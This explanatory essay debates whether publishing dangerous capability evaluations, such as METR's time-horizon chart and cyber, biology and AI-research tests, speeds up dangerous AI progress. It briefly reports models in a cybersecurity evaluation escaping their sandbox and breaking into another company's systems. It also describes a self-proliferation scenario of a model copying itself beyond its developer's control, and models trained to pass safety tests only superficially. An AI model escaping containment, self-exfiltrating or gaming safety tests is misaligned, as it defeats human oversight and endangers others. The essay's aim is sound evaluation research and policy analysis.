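# Do Dangerous Capability Evaluations Speed Up Dangerous AI Capabilities?

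## What dangerous capability evaluations are, and how measuring could speed things up

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research on its own. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model. Independent evaluators and government institutes run them too, and much of what they find is published. The tests are meant to warn developers about what a model can do, so that they have a chance to add safeguards, hold the model back or tell a government.

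Publication may do harm, though. Developers can use a test for a dangerous capability as a target, and rivals, investors and states can learn from a published score what is achievable. Some researchers think this makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Others think the effect is small or is outweighed by the value of the warning, and a third group thinks the effect depends on what is published.

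Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They named nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and "self-proliferation" (a model's ability to escape and keep copies of itself running).

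### From a story of harm to a test

An ordinary benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with known answers. It measures some general skill, and its makers may have no particular danger in mind. Beth Barnes, co-founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explained how a dangerous capability evaluation differs in an interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. METR starts with a story of how something very bad might happen and identifies what the model would have to do in that story. It then works out which of those activities testers can turn into a task that a computer can run repeatedly.

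In one scenario, a model copies itself and survives outside its developer's control. It would need computers to run on, and might pay a criminal group for servers. Testers cannot let a model deal with real criminals, so they write a stand-in, which makes the test less realistic. The most faithful test might be a single task that takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing. That is too expensive to repeat, so testers break it into shorter tasks, ideally the few hard steps that decide success. Each simplification makes the test cheaper and quicker to run, but also more like the material developers use to train models, which may be how measuring a dangerous capability begins to speed it up.

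Cybersecurity evaluations often use a "capture the flag" format. Testers hide a string of text behind a weakness in a computer system, and the model scores by finding the weakness, exploiting it and returning the string. The concern is that a model could help someone carry out an attack on a real system that they could not have managed alone, or carry out such an attack itself.

For biology, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write a workable laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from its genetic code. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading AI model as for those with only the internet. But in a separate trial, where 153 people did multistage work in a laboratory, mid-2025 models made no significant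 difference to who finished. The laboratory trial deserves more weight because it is closer to the harm, though its models are now well over a year old. Both studies compare people with and without a model because the concern is how much it adds to the tools an attacker already has.

For AI research, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Barnes gave Filan a harder example, in which the model itself must improve inference efficiency (how cheaply a model runs) as much as a top engineer could in a day. AI companies would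 pay well for that ability. Few of them have a commercial use for a model that can recover viruses, so the temptation to train models to do well on a hazard test must vary a lot between fields.

A model's first attempt at any of these tasks may be far below its best. Testers can bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers found that asking it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Testers who skip elicitation risk declaring a dangerous model safe, but doing it well means inventing ways to make the model more capable.

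### Thresholds, frameworks and testers

An evaluation score should affect what a developer does. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. Barnes describes tasks that serve as "red or yellow lines". A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each issued one.

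Developers need warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold, because models improve between rounds of testing and safeguards take time to build. A careful developer therefore sets an alarm at a lower capability level, and the gap between the alarm and the threshold is the early-warning margin. For the same reason, Shevlane and colleagues wanted hazard tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could see a model getting closer to a dangerous capability.

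Developers do much of the testing themselves, since they know their models best and have the deepest access. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wide release in 2023. In November 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which relied on a version of the "NanoGPT speedrun", a challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR 2026). METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The UK government's AI Security Institute also runs cyber and biology tests. According to CSIS, the institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months.

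### The time horizon

That way of counting, by length of task, comes up throughout the debate. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It adjusts its tools and prompts for a new model on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Finally it fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a human time *t*:

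*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *a* reflects the model's overall ability, and *b* reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half, which happens when *a* = *b* log *t*.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also based on people new to a project, who are slower than those who know it well.

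The latest values come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human expert about a full working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) noted in January, when it enlarged its older set of tasks, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

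The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

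Automating research also requires judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and according to Faisal, none of the results was good enough to use. A long time horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can automate research.

The size of an early-warning margin depends on how quickly the time horizon doubles. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 100 hours and wants six months' notice. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the developer can set the alarm at about 55 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the alarm has to be set at about 31. Anything that speeds up progress reduces the notice a given alarm provides, and that would include publishing hazard tests if the worry about them is right.

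### The first full statement of the worry

Shevlane and colleagues recommended dangerous capability evaluations but set out the case against their proposal in a section on hazards. Their first concern was that the field might spread dangerous capabilities, or speed up their development, by running these evaluations and sharing materials. They identified four kinds of information that could do this.

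First, a published finding that a model can do something new and harmful could prompt investment in weapons programmes, cyberattack units or tools of digital repression. This has been compared to the 1940s, when, it has been said, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

Evaluation datasets are more directly dual-use, because anyone who obtains the tasks can fine-tune a model on them. Elicitation techniques can also leak. A prompt or fine-tuning method that draws a dangerous skill out of one model may work on similar ones, so the authors urged particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.

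The last kind is the trained model itself. Researchers sometimes make a model dangerous on purpose to study it. The paper distinguishes between using off-the-shelf methods and doing work novel enough to count as a research contribution. It compares the novel work to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities.

Competitive pressure is another possible hazard. If a company shares results before release, its competitors learn what product is coming and may rush their own. Scores on hazard tests also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a competitor may discover from them that it has fallen behind and cut back on safety to catch up. A rough proposal for what developers should report to one another is meant to limit this. The pressure may lead companies to release products sooner or to take less care, and a company can skimp on safety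 without reaching any capability sooner.

Two further hazards on their list have little to do with speed. One is that developers can train models to pass safety tests, so that the models behave well only superficially. The authors suggested held-out tests, which evaluators keep secret so that developers can't train models on them. The other hazard is that a test can do damage while it runs. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

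Shevlane and colleagues argued only that these effects could happen. They did not estimate how large any of them would be, and they still recommended building the tests.

### Two effects and one question

Their list mixes two mechanisms that require different evidence. The target effect is faster progress because developers use a hazard test, or something built from it, as a goal to improve on. The signal effect is faster progress because rivals, investors or states learn from a published result what is possible or who is ahead. Either effect can occur without the other, the target effect when a dataset is released without scores and the signal effect when a score is published for a secret test. Elicitation techniques and trained models fit these categories less well, since releasing them gives others a method or the capability itself.

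Recent work offers only weak hints of both effects. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields that developers had explicitly targeted and in which a computer can check the answer. Targeting therefore coincided with faster progress, but developers had strong commercial reasons to want models that program better, with or without hazard tests.

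METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without most of its most informative evidence, which Anthropic had redacted as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic seems to take the signal effect seriously, at least for detailed evidence, since METR could still publish its broad conclusions. But companies also keep secrets from competitors for ordinary business reasons.

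The question that matters is how much earlier a dangerous capability arrives because someone published a measurement of it. Suppose a model first reaches some dangerous level in March 2028, but would have reached it in May 2028 if the testers had run the same tests and kept everything to themselves. The counterfactual speed-up is two months. A developer that trains on its own unpublished test may also hasten the capability, but publication doesn't cause that speed-up. A rise in scores after a test is published is not enough alone to show that publication sped up the capability, because the capability may have been on its way already, or scores may have risen without the capability improving.

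Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed if the testers had published nothing, and the time-horizon chart is too imprecise to estimate it from. At the present doubling time, one extra month of progress raises a model's time horizon by about a fifth. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 in January was 2.3 times its central estimate, a difference equal to more than four months of progress. A speed-up of a month or two would therefore fall within the margin of error for a single model.

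The answer may also depend on whose capabilities we mean. A published elicitation technique may save a small group with a downloaded model a year of work but be of no use to a leading developer with thousands of engineers.

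## The view that publishing these measurements speeds up dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues thought the tests were worth building despite the hazards, but some people in AI safety have since decided that certain measurements do more harm than good. The fullest statement of their case is the essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (June 2026). The essayist, who worked on several capability evaluations and made one of the tasks in METR's suite, is now "less proud" of that work and thinks, but is not sure, that METR's time horizon chart raises the risk of AI causing human extinction.

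The chart is only partly a hazard test. METR uses it to judge how close models are to working alone for long periods, which matters for the automation of AI research. But many of the tasks are software work, which customers also pay for, and the essayist treats the chart as a measure of "general AI capabilities". An argument against publishing the chart may not apply to a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus.

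### Who benefits from the chart

The essayist first asks whose decisions the chart informs. Safety researchers use it to plan their work and to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. METR, for instance, extrapolated the time horizon six months ahead when it concluded that further development from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would pose low risk. But many other people read the chart too. The essayist looked at the most influential pieces that cite it, including an investment case by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and found that they emphasize safety no more than other writing about AI does, though the essayist acknowledges that this was not a systematic survey.

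The essayist next argues that companies, investors and suppliers profit from automating work, while everyone else bears the risks and the job losses. If this is a power struggle, information that helps the industry more than the public makes matters worse. The essayist thinks the chart helps the industry more, because people who use AI every day already have a good idea of what it can do.

That last claim is doubtful. The essayist concedes that most people's idea of AI is about six months old. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, someone six months behind underestimates it by a factor of about three. People also learn little from daily use about how fast models are improving, which a legislator needs to know when drafting a law that takes effect in two years. The best counter-argument, according to the essayist, is that governments do seem to learn from evidence like the chart.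 The essayist concludes at this point that the chart shifts power towards governments, investors and AI companies and away from the public, which "might or might not be net-positive".

This half of the argument doesn't show that the chart does harm or speeds up AI development. A company could use the chart to set a product's price without building its next model any sooner. The essayist uses the history of computer chips to argue that a useful chart also speeds up development.

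### The parallel with Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The essayist argues that although Moore's law sounds like a description of nature, it worked as a target for how fast the industry ought to go. Moore came to a similar view, saying in 2000, "So everybody invests to move at least as fast as that curve suggests." METR itself has compared the time horizon to Moore's law, and the essayist thinks the comparison is more apt than it looks, because METR's chart helps to cause the trend it reports.

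This can happen even if nobody trains a model on METR's tasks or aims for a longer time horizon, though the essayist believes that some companies do aim for one. It is a form of the signal effect in which an expectation about next year spreads, rather than news of a particular result. Keeping the tasks secret would do nothing to prevent it.

The essay relies mainly on Carver Mead, the Caltech computer scientist who coined the phrase "Moore's law". In 1992 Mead said that the law didn't feel like physics to people living through it, and that it was about "what you're allowed to believe". The essay's quotation stops there, but the rest, which is in Schaller (1996), *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, supports the argument better. Mead said that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". Some engineers then did calculations and found that the trend could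 continue, which gave others permission to believe it. After two or three generations of chips, people were ready to believe in a couple more without knowing how to make them.

Those calculations could have contradicted Moore's law, so belief in it had some independent support. Nobody has equivalent calculations for the time horizon. The known scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, but they don't predict when a model will reach a 100-hour time horizon. Anyone who believes that the trend will continue is therefore relying heavily on METR's chart, which supports the essayist's argument.

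Mollick's detailed study *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) found that for about the first 20 years, Moore's prediction mostly followed the industry's progress, although popular histories such as the Computer History Museum's *1965* and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* use the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". Moore and others revised the prediction as the industry changed. Speaking of 1975, Moore told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". By then, chips had been improving exponentially for well over a decade. The time horizon had likewise been doubling for about six years when METR published its chart in March 2025, so the chart could have caused only the growth that came afterwards.

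Mollick also describes how the law came to look so reliable. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what the industry could make, and had left a gap from 1965 to 1968 because he found no such chips from those years. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reused the graph in two widely read articles without explaining this, and readers came to think the industry's progress had been smoother than it was. A curve can evidently persuade people without being very accurate, so METR's wide margins of error don't weaken the essayist's argument.

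According to Mollick, competition from Japan did much to keep up the pace of chip development in the early 1980s. American companies were late with the 64K generation of memory chips because they had tried to use techniques that would prepare them for the next generation. In earlier years the whole industry would have been late together. This time Japanese companies, which had upgraded their older designs, reached the market almost two years ahead and took most of it. The delay would have lost American companies those sales even if no one had drawn Moore's curve.

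The prophecy later became a formal plan. Lécuyer, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), portrays Moore as more calculating than Mollick does, and presents the law as a tool Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could stay on the curve only if other companies developed the right materials and machines in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and set up national and then international "roadmaps" of future technology. Schaller notes that a central assumption of the 1994 American roadmap was that Moore's law would continue.

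A roadmap gives companies that depend on each other a shared timetable, so they can all invest with some confidence. A chip maker can't etch finer lines until one supplier has built the machine and another has developed the chemicals, and each has to start years ahead. A supplier that is late holds up all the others, and one that is early has nobody to sell to. The economist Kenneth Flamm says Moore's prediction became a "technology coordination mechanism" for equipment makers, chip makers and their customers.

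There is some sign that this worked. By Flamm's figures, a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years before 1995, about every two years from 1995 to 2014, and about every four years after that. The speed-up came just after the 1994 roadmap, so coordination may well have caused part of it. If coordination caused all of it, then progress that would have taken three years took two. A published curve that did as much for AI would bring a dangerous capability due in three years forward by a year, which is a large speed-up. But expectations could not maintain the pace indefinitely, since chip makers had strong reasons to stay on the curve after 2014 and still fell behind it.

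It's hard to see how a time horizon could coordinate suppliers like this. The chip roadmap gave the makers of manufacturing equipment a technical specification to work towards. A power company can't work out how many megawatts to supply from a forecast that models will manage 100-hour tasks by a certain date, and a chip designer can't work out how much memory to add, because there are many ways of building such a model. The essayist stresses that Moore founded a chip company and wasn't a forecaster, but this weakens the parallel, since Moore could make Intel follow Moore's law, while METR measures and forecasts and doesn't build models.

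The remaining mechanism is looser, in which companies use a curve to predict how fast their rivals are likely to move. Schaller quotes an industry observer who said that a company can work out what its competitors will be doing in 18 months by doubling the figure for today's processing power. AI developers could use METR's chart in a similar way. But progress has since become faster than the pace the chart originally showed, and the chart may or may not have contributed.

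This premise most needs evidence. For chips, there is testimony from people who helped set the pace, above all Moore. The essay cites none from anyone who decides an AI company's budget or schedule. The closest it comes is the introduction to *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview with METR's Beth Barnes, which describes AI companies as wanting to "harness" the trend, but that is the podcast's wording, not a company's. To make the case, someone would have to find a developer, investor or supplier that spent more, or spent sooner, because of the curve, and show that it wouldn't have done so anyway because of its own tests and its rivals' products.

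### Steiner's and Leahy's criticisms

Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint more bluntly, asking anyone who considers capability benchmarks safety work to explain their reasoning. Steiner found little value for personal research in knowing how good models are at machine-learning tasks, and was unsure what a legislator would do with the information. But it seemed obviously valuable to someone building an AI to do machine-learning research, who could use a benchmark to find where the AI needed to improve.

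Several replies were about politics. Rules that restrict AI need thresholds, and officials who doubt that AI will matter much might agree to a rule that applies only once a model passes some test. Another participant thought that benchmarks could win over sceptics, but pointed out that scepticism also limits AI developers' funding. A test that convinces people AI is powerful will lead some of them to regulate it and others to invest in it. Defenders of benchmarks can't easily avoid this, because a more convincing test has a stronger effect on both groups.

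Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, argued in an interview that AI companies use the scientists who make evaluations much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers, to create confusion about whether the product is dangerous. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators let companies carry on until someone proves that a particular model is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that their research is safe. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access to models, and the adviser reports hearing from insiders that they would lose this access if they criticised the companies in public. The adviser also argues that the companies get free testing and good publicity, while the people doing the testing aren't campaigning for binding rules.

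Some of the facts aren't in dispute. METR stated in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight". METR also acknowledges on its website that AI companies give it access to their models and the tokens to run them. But the adviser goes too far in writing that the regulations evaluators rely on don't exist. One critic replied with a list that included the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said that evaluators' work had helped get such laws passed. The cigarette comparison fits METR badly, because METR's best-known finding is that AI is improving very fast.

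Leahy's charge bears on speed only indirectly. If evaluations delay regulation that would have slowed the companies down, capabilities arrive sooner, even if nobody trains on a test or learns anything from a score. His charge is also in tension with the essay's argument. The essayist worries that measurements make AI look impressive to investors, while Leahy and the ControlAI adviser worry that they make it look under control to everyone else. Both could be right about different results, since a long time horizon may excite investors and a finding that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold may reassure legislators. But the remedies differ, because fixing the first problem would mean publishing fewer impressive results and fixing the second would mean publishing fewer reassuring ones.

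### Tests that take a side

The essayist wants METR to keep testing and praises almost all of its other work, but proposes that it shift effort from measuring general capability to tests that reflect an opinion about how AI should develop. The essayist's example is monitorability, meaning how easily a person or program watching a model can tell what it is really doing. METR has published early work on testing this. The proposal would use the target effect to improve oversight, since a company that tries to raise its time horizon ends up with a more capable model, whereas one that tries to raise its monitorability score should end up with a model that is easier to oversee.

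Steiner's doubts were mostly about benchmarks for machine learning, software and research. Steiner found bioweapons tests less puzzling, because companies have a commercial reason to use them to make their products safer. Companies don't want to sell a chatbot that helps with a biological attack, and a test lets them check whether their safeguards work. But the same questions can also be used to make a model more dangerous. One participant, who had worked on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, worried that somebody might use it to make a model better at helping with such weapons.

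The case against publication therefore depends on how much companies want the ability in question, and is much stronger for AI research than for virology. Cybersecurity falls in between, because a model that finds weaknesses for attackers also finds them for defenders, who will pay for that ability.

Tests of desirable properties also have problems. A model could learn to be easy to monitor only during the test. Companies may also have little reason to try to improve the score. Chip makers kept to Moore's curve partly because doing so brought improvements they already wanted. "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously," Moore said in 1995, referring to speed, power consumption, reliability and above all cost. Making a model easier to monitor doesn't obviously make it faster, cheaper or more useful, so a monitorability chart may not motivate companies as much as the essayist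 says the time horizon does.

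## The view that the speed-up is small or outweighed

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe still want these tests built and the results published. In 2023 a grantmaker planning to fund better measurements of what language models can do asked 47 senior people in AI safety whether that would do more good than harm. The grantmaker expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought it worthwhile. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea, though more than a third felt torn. The survey wasn't neutral, since the grantmaker chose whom to ask, had a lot of influence over funding in the field and could see who had answered what.

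Other defenders of publication go further than the grantmaker and doubt that it speeds things up much at all.

### What the companies already know

Beth Barnes took this view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, before METR had published its time horizon chart. She thought it rather prideful to assume that METR's team of about ten researchers was speeding up multibillion-dollar companies. It seemed to her that the companies mostly knew METR's results already. She added that if METR's tests did speed up such large projects, METR should be able to sell its test-writing for very large sums.

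Companies can also decide what to improve based on what their customers want, since customers pay for models that finish the job and may leave when a rival's model does it better. An employee of a leading AI company, answering worries about METR's chart, wrote that ordinary users choosing between providers don't know or care about benchmark results. The employee said the company did care about long tasks and AI research, but not because of METR's benchmark. In episode 47 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of METR said that METR chose software tasks partly because developers were already aiming for them, though he called this the sketchiest of his three reasons.

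A METR employee, speaking personally, has listed what we should expect to see if the main effect of METR's time-horizon chart were to attract investment in self-improving AI: companies asking METR how to make their models better agents, business customers choosing suppliers by time horizon, and roadmaps with targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. The employee saw none of this. The test is fair, but outsiders rarely see companies' roadmaps, and the list leaves out investors. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* quotes Sequoia's investors calling long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on, with METR's chart as their evidence. It also quotes an OpenAI employee, presumably at least half joking, who said the chart had become a "load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets.

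The argument from commercial incentives works only if public and private tests are substitutes. A large company checking its own model can probably use either. But customers, investors and recruits can also use public scores to compare rivals, and they have little reason to trust a company's private score for that purpose.

Companies may not have good private tests either. Barnes told AXRP that she had seen little evidence of really good ones. She said that making tests is tedious and that most researchers would rather do something else. METR had to organize the timing of humans on its tasks itself, because the commercial data suppliers were either unwilling to work with it or not good enough. If AI companies neglect this work, METR's tests give them something they lack. Barnes recognizes that her critics could cite this neglect to explain the lack of a market for METR's services, but they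 would have to believe that very rich companies are irrationally underspending on tests.

METR, an outside evaluator, got much more out of models on KernelBench than the public leaderboard showed. KernelBench tests whether a model can write faster kernels, the low-level programs that do an AI system's arithmetic on a chip. Models on the leaderboard sped kernels up by only 1% to 5%, which is nearly useless. After one METR researcher spent four weeks on elicitation, models could roughly double the speed for about $30, where a human expert would cost hundreds. Barnes thinks the leading companies had a similar understanding of what models could do, because faster kernels save them a lot of money. But she agreed with her interviewer that less advanced developers might learn more from such a result, so her argument is much stronger for the leading companies than for those following them.

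She also said that METR had released too few tasks for anyone to train on directly. But METR has published descriptions of its tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could train on similar ones. METR is also no longer so tiny. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is still far less than an AI company's budget, but an organization with a small budget can still publish an influential chart.

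### Whether the chart came too late

One reply to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* disputed the parallel with Moore's law. It pointed out that METR published the chart only after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, so the chart cannot have influenced the development of that model or any earlier one.

The reply leaves open whether the chart sped up later progress. The doubling time is now about half the seven months that METR first reported, but most of that change came before publication, so it supports the essayist less than it may appear to. Rein recalls that a colleague drew the first version of the chart in December 2024, using only that year's models, and that it already showed a doubling every four months. METR got the seven-month figure when it added older models. *METR Time Horizons* also dates the change to around 2024, with time horizons growing about threefold a year before then and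 tenfold a year more recently.

These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that the chart brought today's time horizons forward by about two months if it caused the whole difference in pace. In the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 5.6 doublings. At the four-month pace of 2024, the same growth would have taken a little over 22 months. Two months isn't a strict upper limit, because Rein himself calls it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate trends to 10 or 15 models, and growth might have slowed without the chart. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Still, if publishing the chart had transformed the pace of AI development, the difference ought to be larger.

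According to the same reply, scaling laws are more like physics than like Moore's law because they don't depend on anyone's will. That is true of the relation between a model's computing power and its performance. But METR plots time horizons against calendar dates, and companies decide how much computing power to buy each year. Rein sees the trend as closer to an economic model, in which competing firms keep putting in more resources. The expectations of investors and managers could therefore affect the trend, as the essayist says.

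Rein had expected those decisions to make any trend erratic, since so much seemed to depend on things like which company Nvidia's chief executive favoured with chips, but the trend turned out to be remarkably steady. If chip deals barely affect it, one chart would have to be very persuasive to change it. The comparison isn't exact, because a chip deal helps one company at another's expense, whereas a chart that everyone reads could push all of them in the same direction.

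### Hazards that nobody sells

Some defenders of dangerous capability evaluations think the target effect is a minor worry when companies have no commercial use for the capability being tested, such as knowledge of how to make weapons.

One dispute about whether safety-minded people should build benchmarks concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from early 2025 with difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 13.4% when the benchmark came out, and the best model in April 2026 scored 44.7%. One participant said that benchmarks had been a core method of improving AI for more than a decade, and that people who care about safety should leave them to others. Another replied that decision makers need to know how close AI is to enabling bioterrorism, cybercrime or automated research. The second participant wasn't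 concerned that AI researchers would try to raise scores on bioterrorism or cybercrime, but thought automated research was "much dicier".

The critic then conceded that the objection applied only to capabilities that companies have some reason to improve, but still worried about dishonest companies and about chemistry and biology questions that aren't specific to misuse. The defender agreed that tests specific to misuse were much less troubling than general ones such as Humanity's Last Exam. A test's subject is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will train towards it. The same biology test could include questions about why a virus culture has failed and about how to get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier's checks. A vaccine maker would pay for a model that can answer the first question, but hardly any honest customer would pay for one that can answer the second.

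The argument fails for abilities that are both dangerous and commercially valuable, such as AI research. Barnes worries about this ability most, and considers it roughly both necessary and sufficient for really dangerous things to happen. The first very dangerous models will probably lack some of the skills needed to take over, but a model that is good at AI research could improve itself until it had them. It is therefore only partly reassuring that nobody wants a better score on weapons knowledge, because a company could use a model that is good at research to get one with that knowledge.

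Even for weapons, this argument is about motives, and the record of what developers have trained on could contradict it. It also covers only the target effect, so it doesn't address the concern of Shevlane and colleagues that a published finding could prompt investment in weapons programmes.

### The value of a warning

Barnes told AXRP that METR's basic mission is to keep dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise. She particularly fears that a company will build a very dangerous model for its own use without anyone outside knowing. The danger begins before release, because someone could steal the model or misuse it inside the company. The company will also have spent so much on training that it will find it hard not to use the model.

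For this reason Barnes is sceptical of the usual practice of testing models just before release. If the tests delay the release, outsiders have to wait longer to examine the model and warn of any dangers. A company can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, unless it has let people download it. She would rather companies tested their existing models before starting a large training run, and tested again during the run. She most wants to avoid an arbitrarily large gap between what companies have internally and what anyone outside has meaningfully overseen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* addresses the same gap, and identifies what companies should disclose about the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of models they run internally. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We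 need to know what's happening with AI* that the public should hear about new capabilities sooner after companies notice them.

But a warning could still be worth less than the time lost by publishing it. Barnes says she used to think that safety and capabilities advanced independently, so any speed-up in capabilities was a loss. She now thinks that investment in both depends on how capable people believe AI to be. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 24 months and publication brings it forward by two. Safety researchers would get as much done in the remaining 22 months if publication raised their monthly output by about 9%. Barnes expects the gain to be substantial, because many people joined the field only after seeing ChatGPT or GPT-4, and because governments act only once a capability is obvious. However, adding people doesn't speed up some safety work, such as passing a law, which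 may take a legislature two years whatever METR publishes.

Paul Christiano, whose research centre incubated METR, made the fullest case for this view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He argued, for instance, that developers who underestimate a model will guard it badly or assume that it can't tell a test from the real world. He also argued that making more people enthusiastic about AI speeds it up little, because those who most want to build it quickly are already short of computing power and trained staff. He thought clear evidence would affect policy much more than it would affect the pace of development.

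Christiano also argued that a later slowdown offsets part of any speed-up, because early investment uses up the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day in 2023 would slow it by half a day later, when AI is very powerful and a day is worth about twice as much to safety researchers. On those guesses, the later half day exactly makes up for the day lost. But he was open to a later slowdown of anywhere from zero to 0.9 days, which gives a result between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8 days, measured in 2023 days.

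This part of his case is weaker now. He thought language model agents were attracting too little investment for their importance, and he expected work in neglected areas to bring more benefit than work in well-funded ones. By 2026 Sequoia was telling investors to bet on agents. Christiano and Barnes also saw agents as a relatively safe route to powerful AI, because people can read the steps they take to reach a result. But in her 80,000 Hours interview Barnes worried that this advantage was fading, since training that rewards only the right answer does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in plain English.

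Barnes also argues that silence gives poor protection. If four weeks' work can uncover a dangerous ability, someone else will eventually do that work, and it is better to know first. That seems right for abilities that many people are looking for. But after METR tested GPT-4, outsiders found fewer ways to get more out of it than METR had expected, so a hidden ability may stay hidden longer than she suggests.

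The warning METR can provide is also limited in practice. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that METR and other independent organizations are "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build benchmarks fast enough.

### Who needs to know

The argument that evaluations provide warning shows that somebody outside the companies must know what their models can do, but not that everybody must. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, notes that commitments tied to capability thresholds rely on accurate tests. A developer or a regulator could run those tests and keep the scores private.

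METR already works partly in this way. In 2026 it reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had access to results of Anthropic's internal monitoring and to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR (2026) told the public that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Readers learned METR's verdict and main reasons without seeing everything METR had seen. This arrangement requires the company to cooperate and readers to trust METR.

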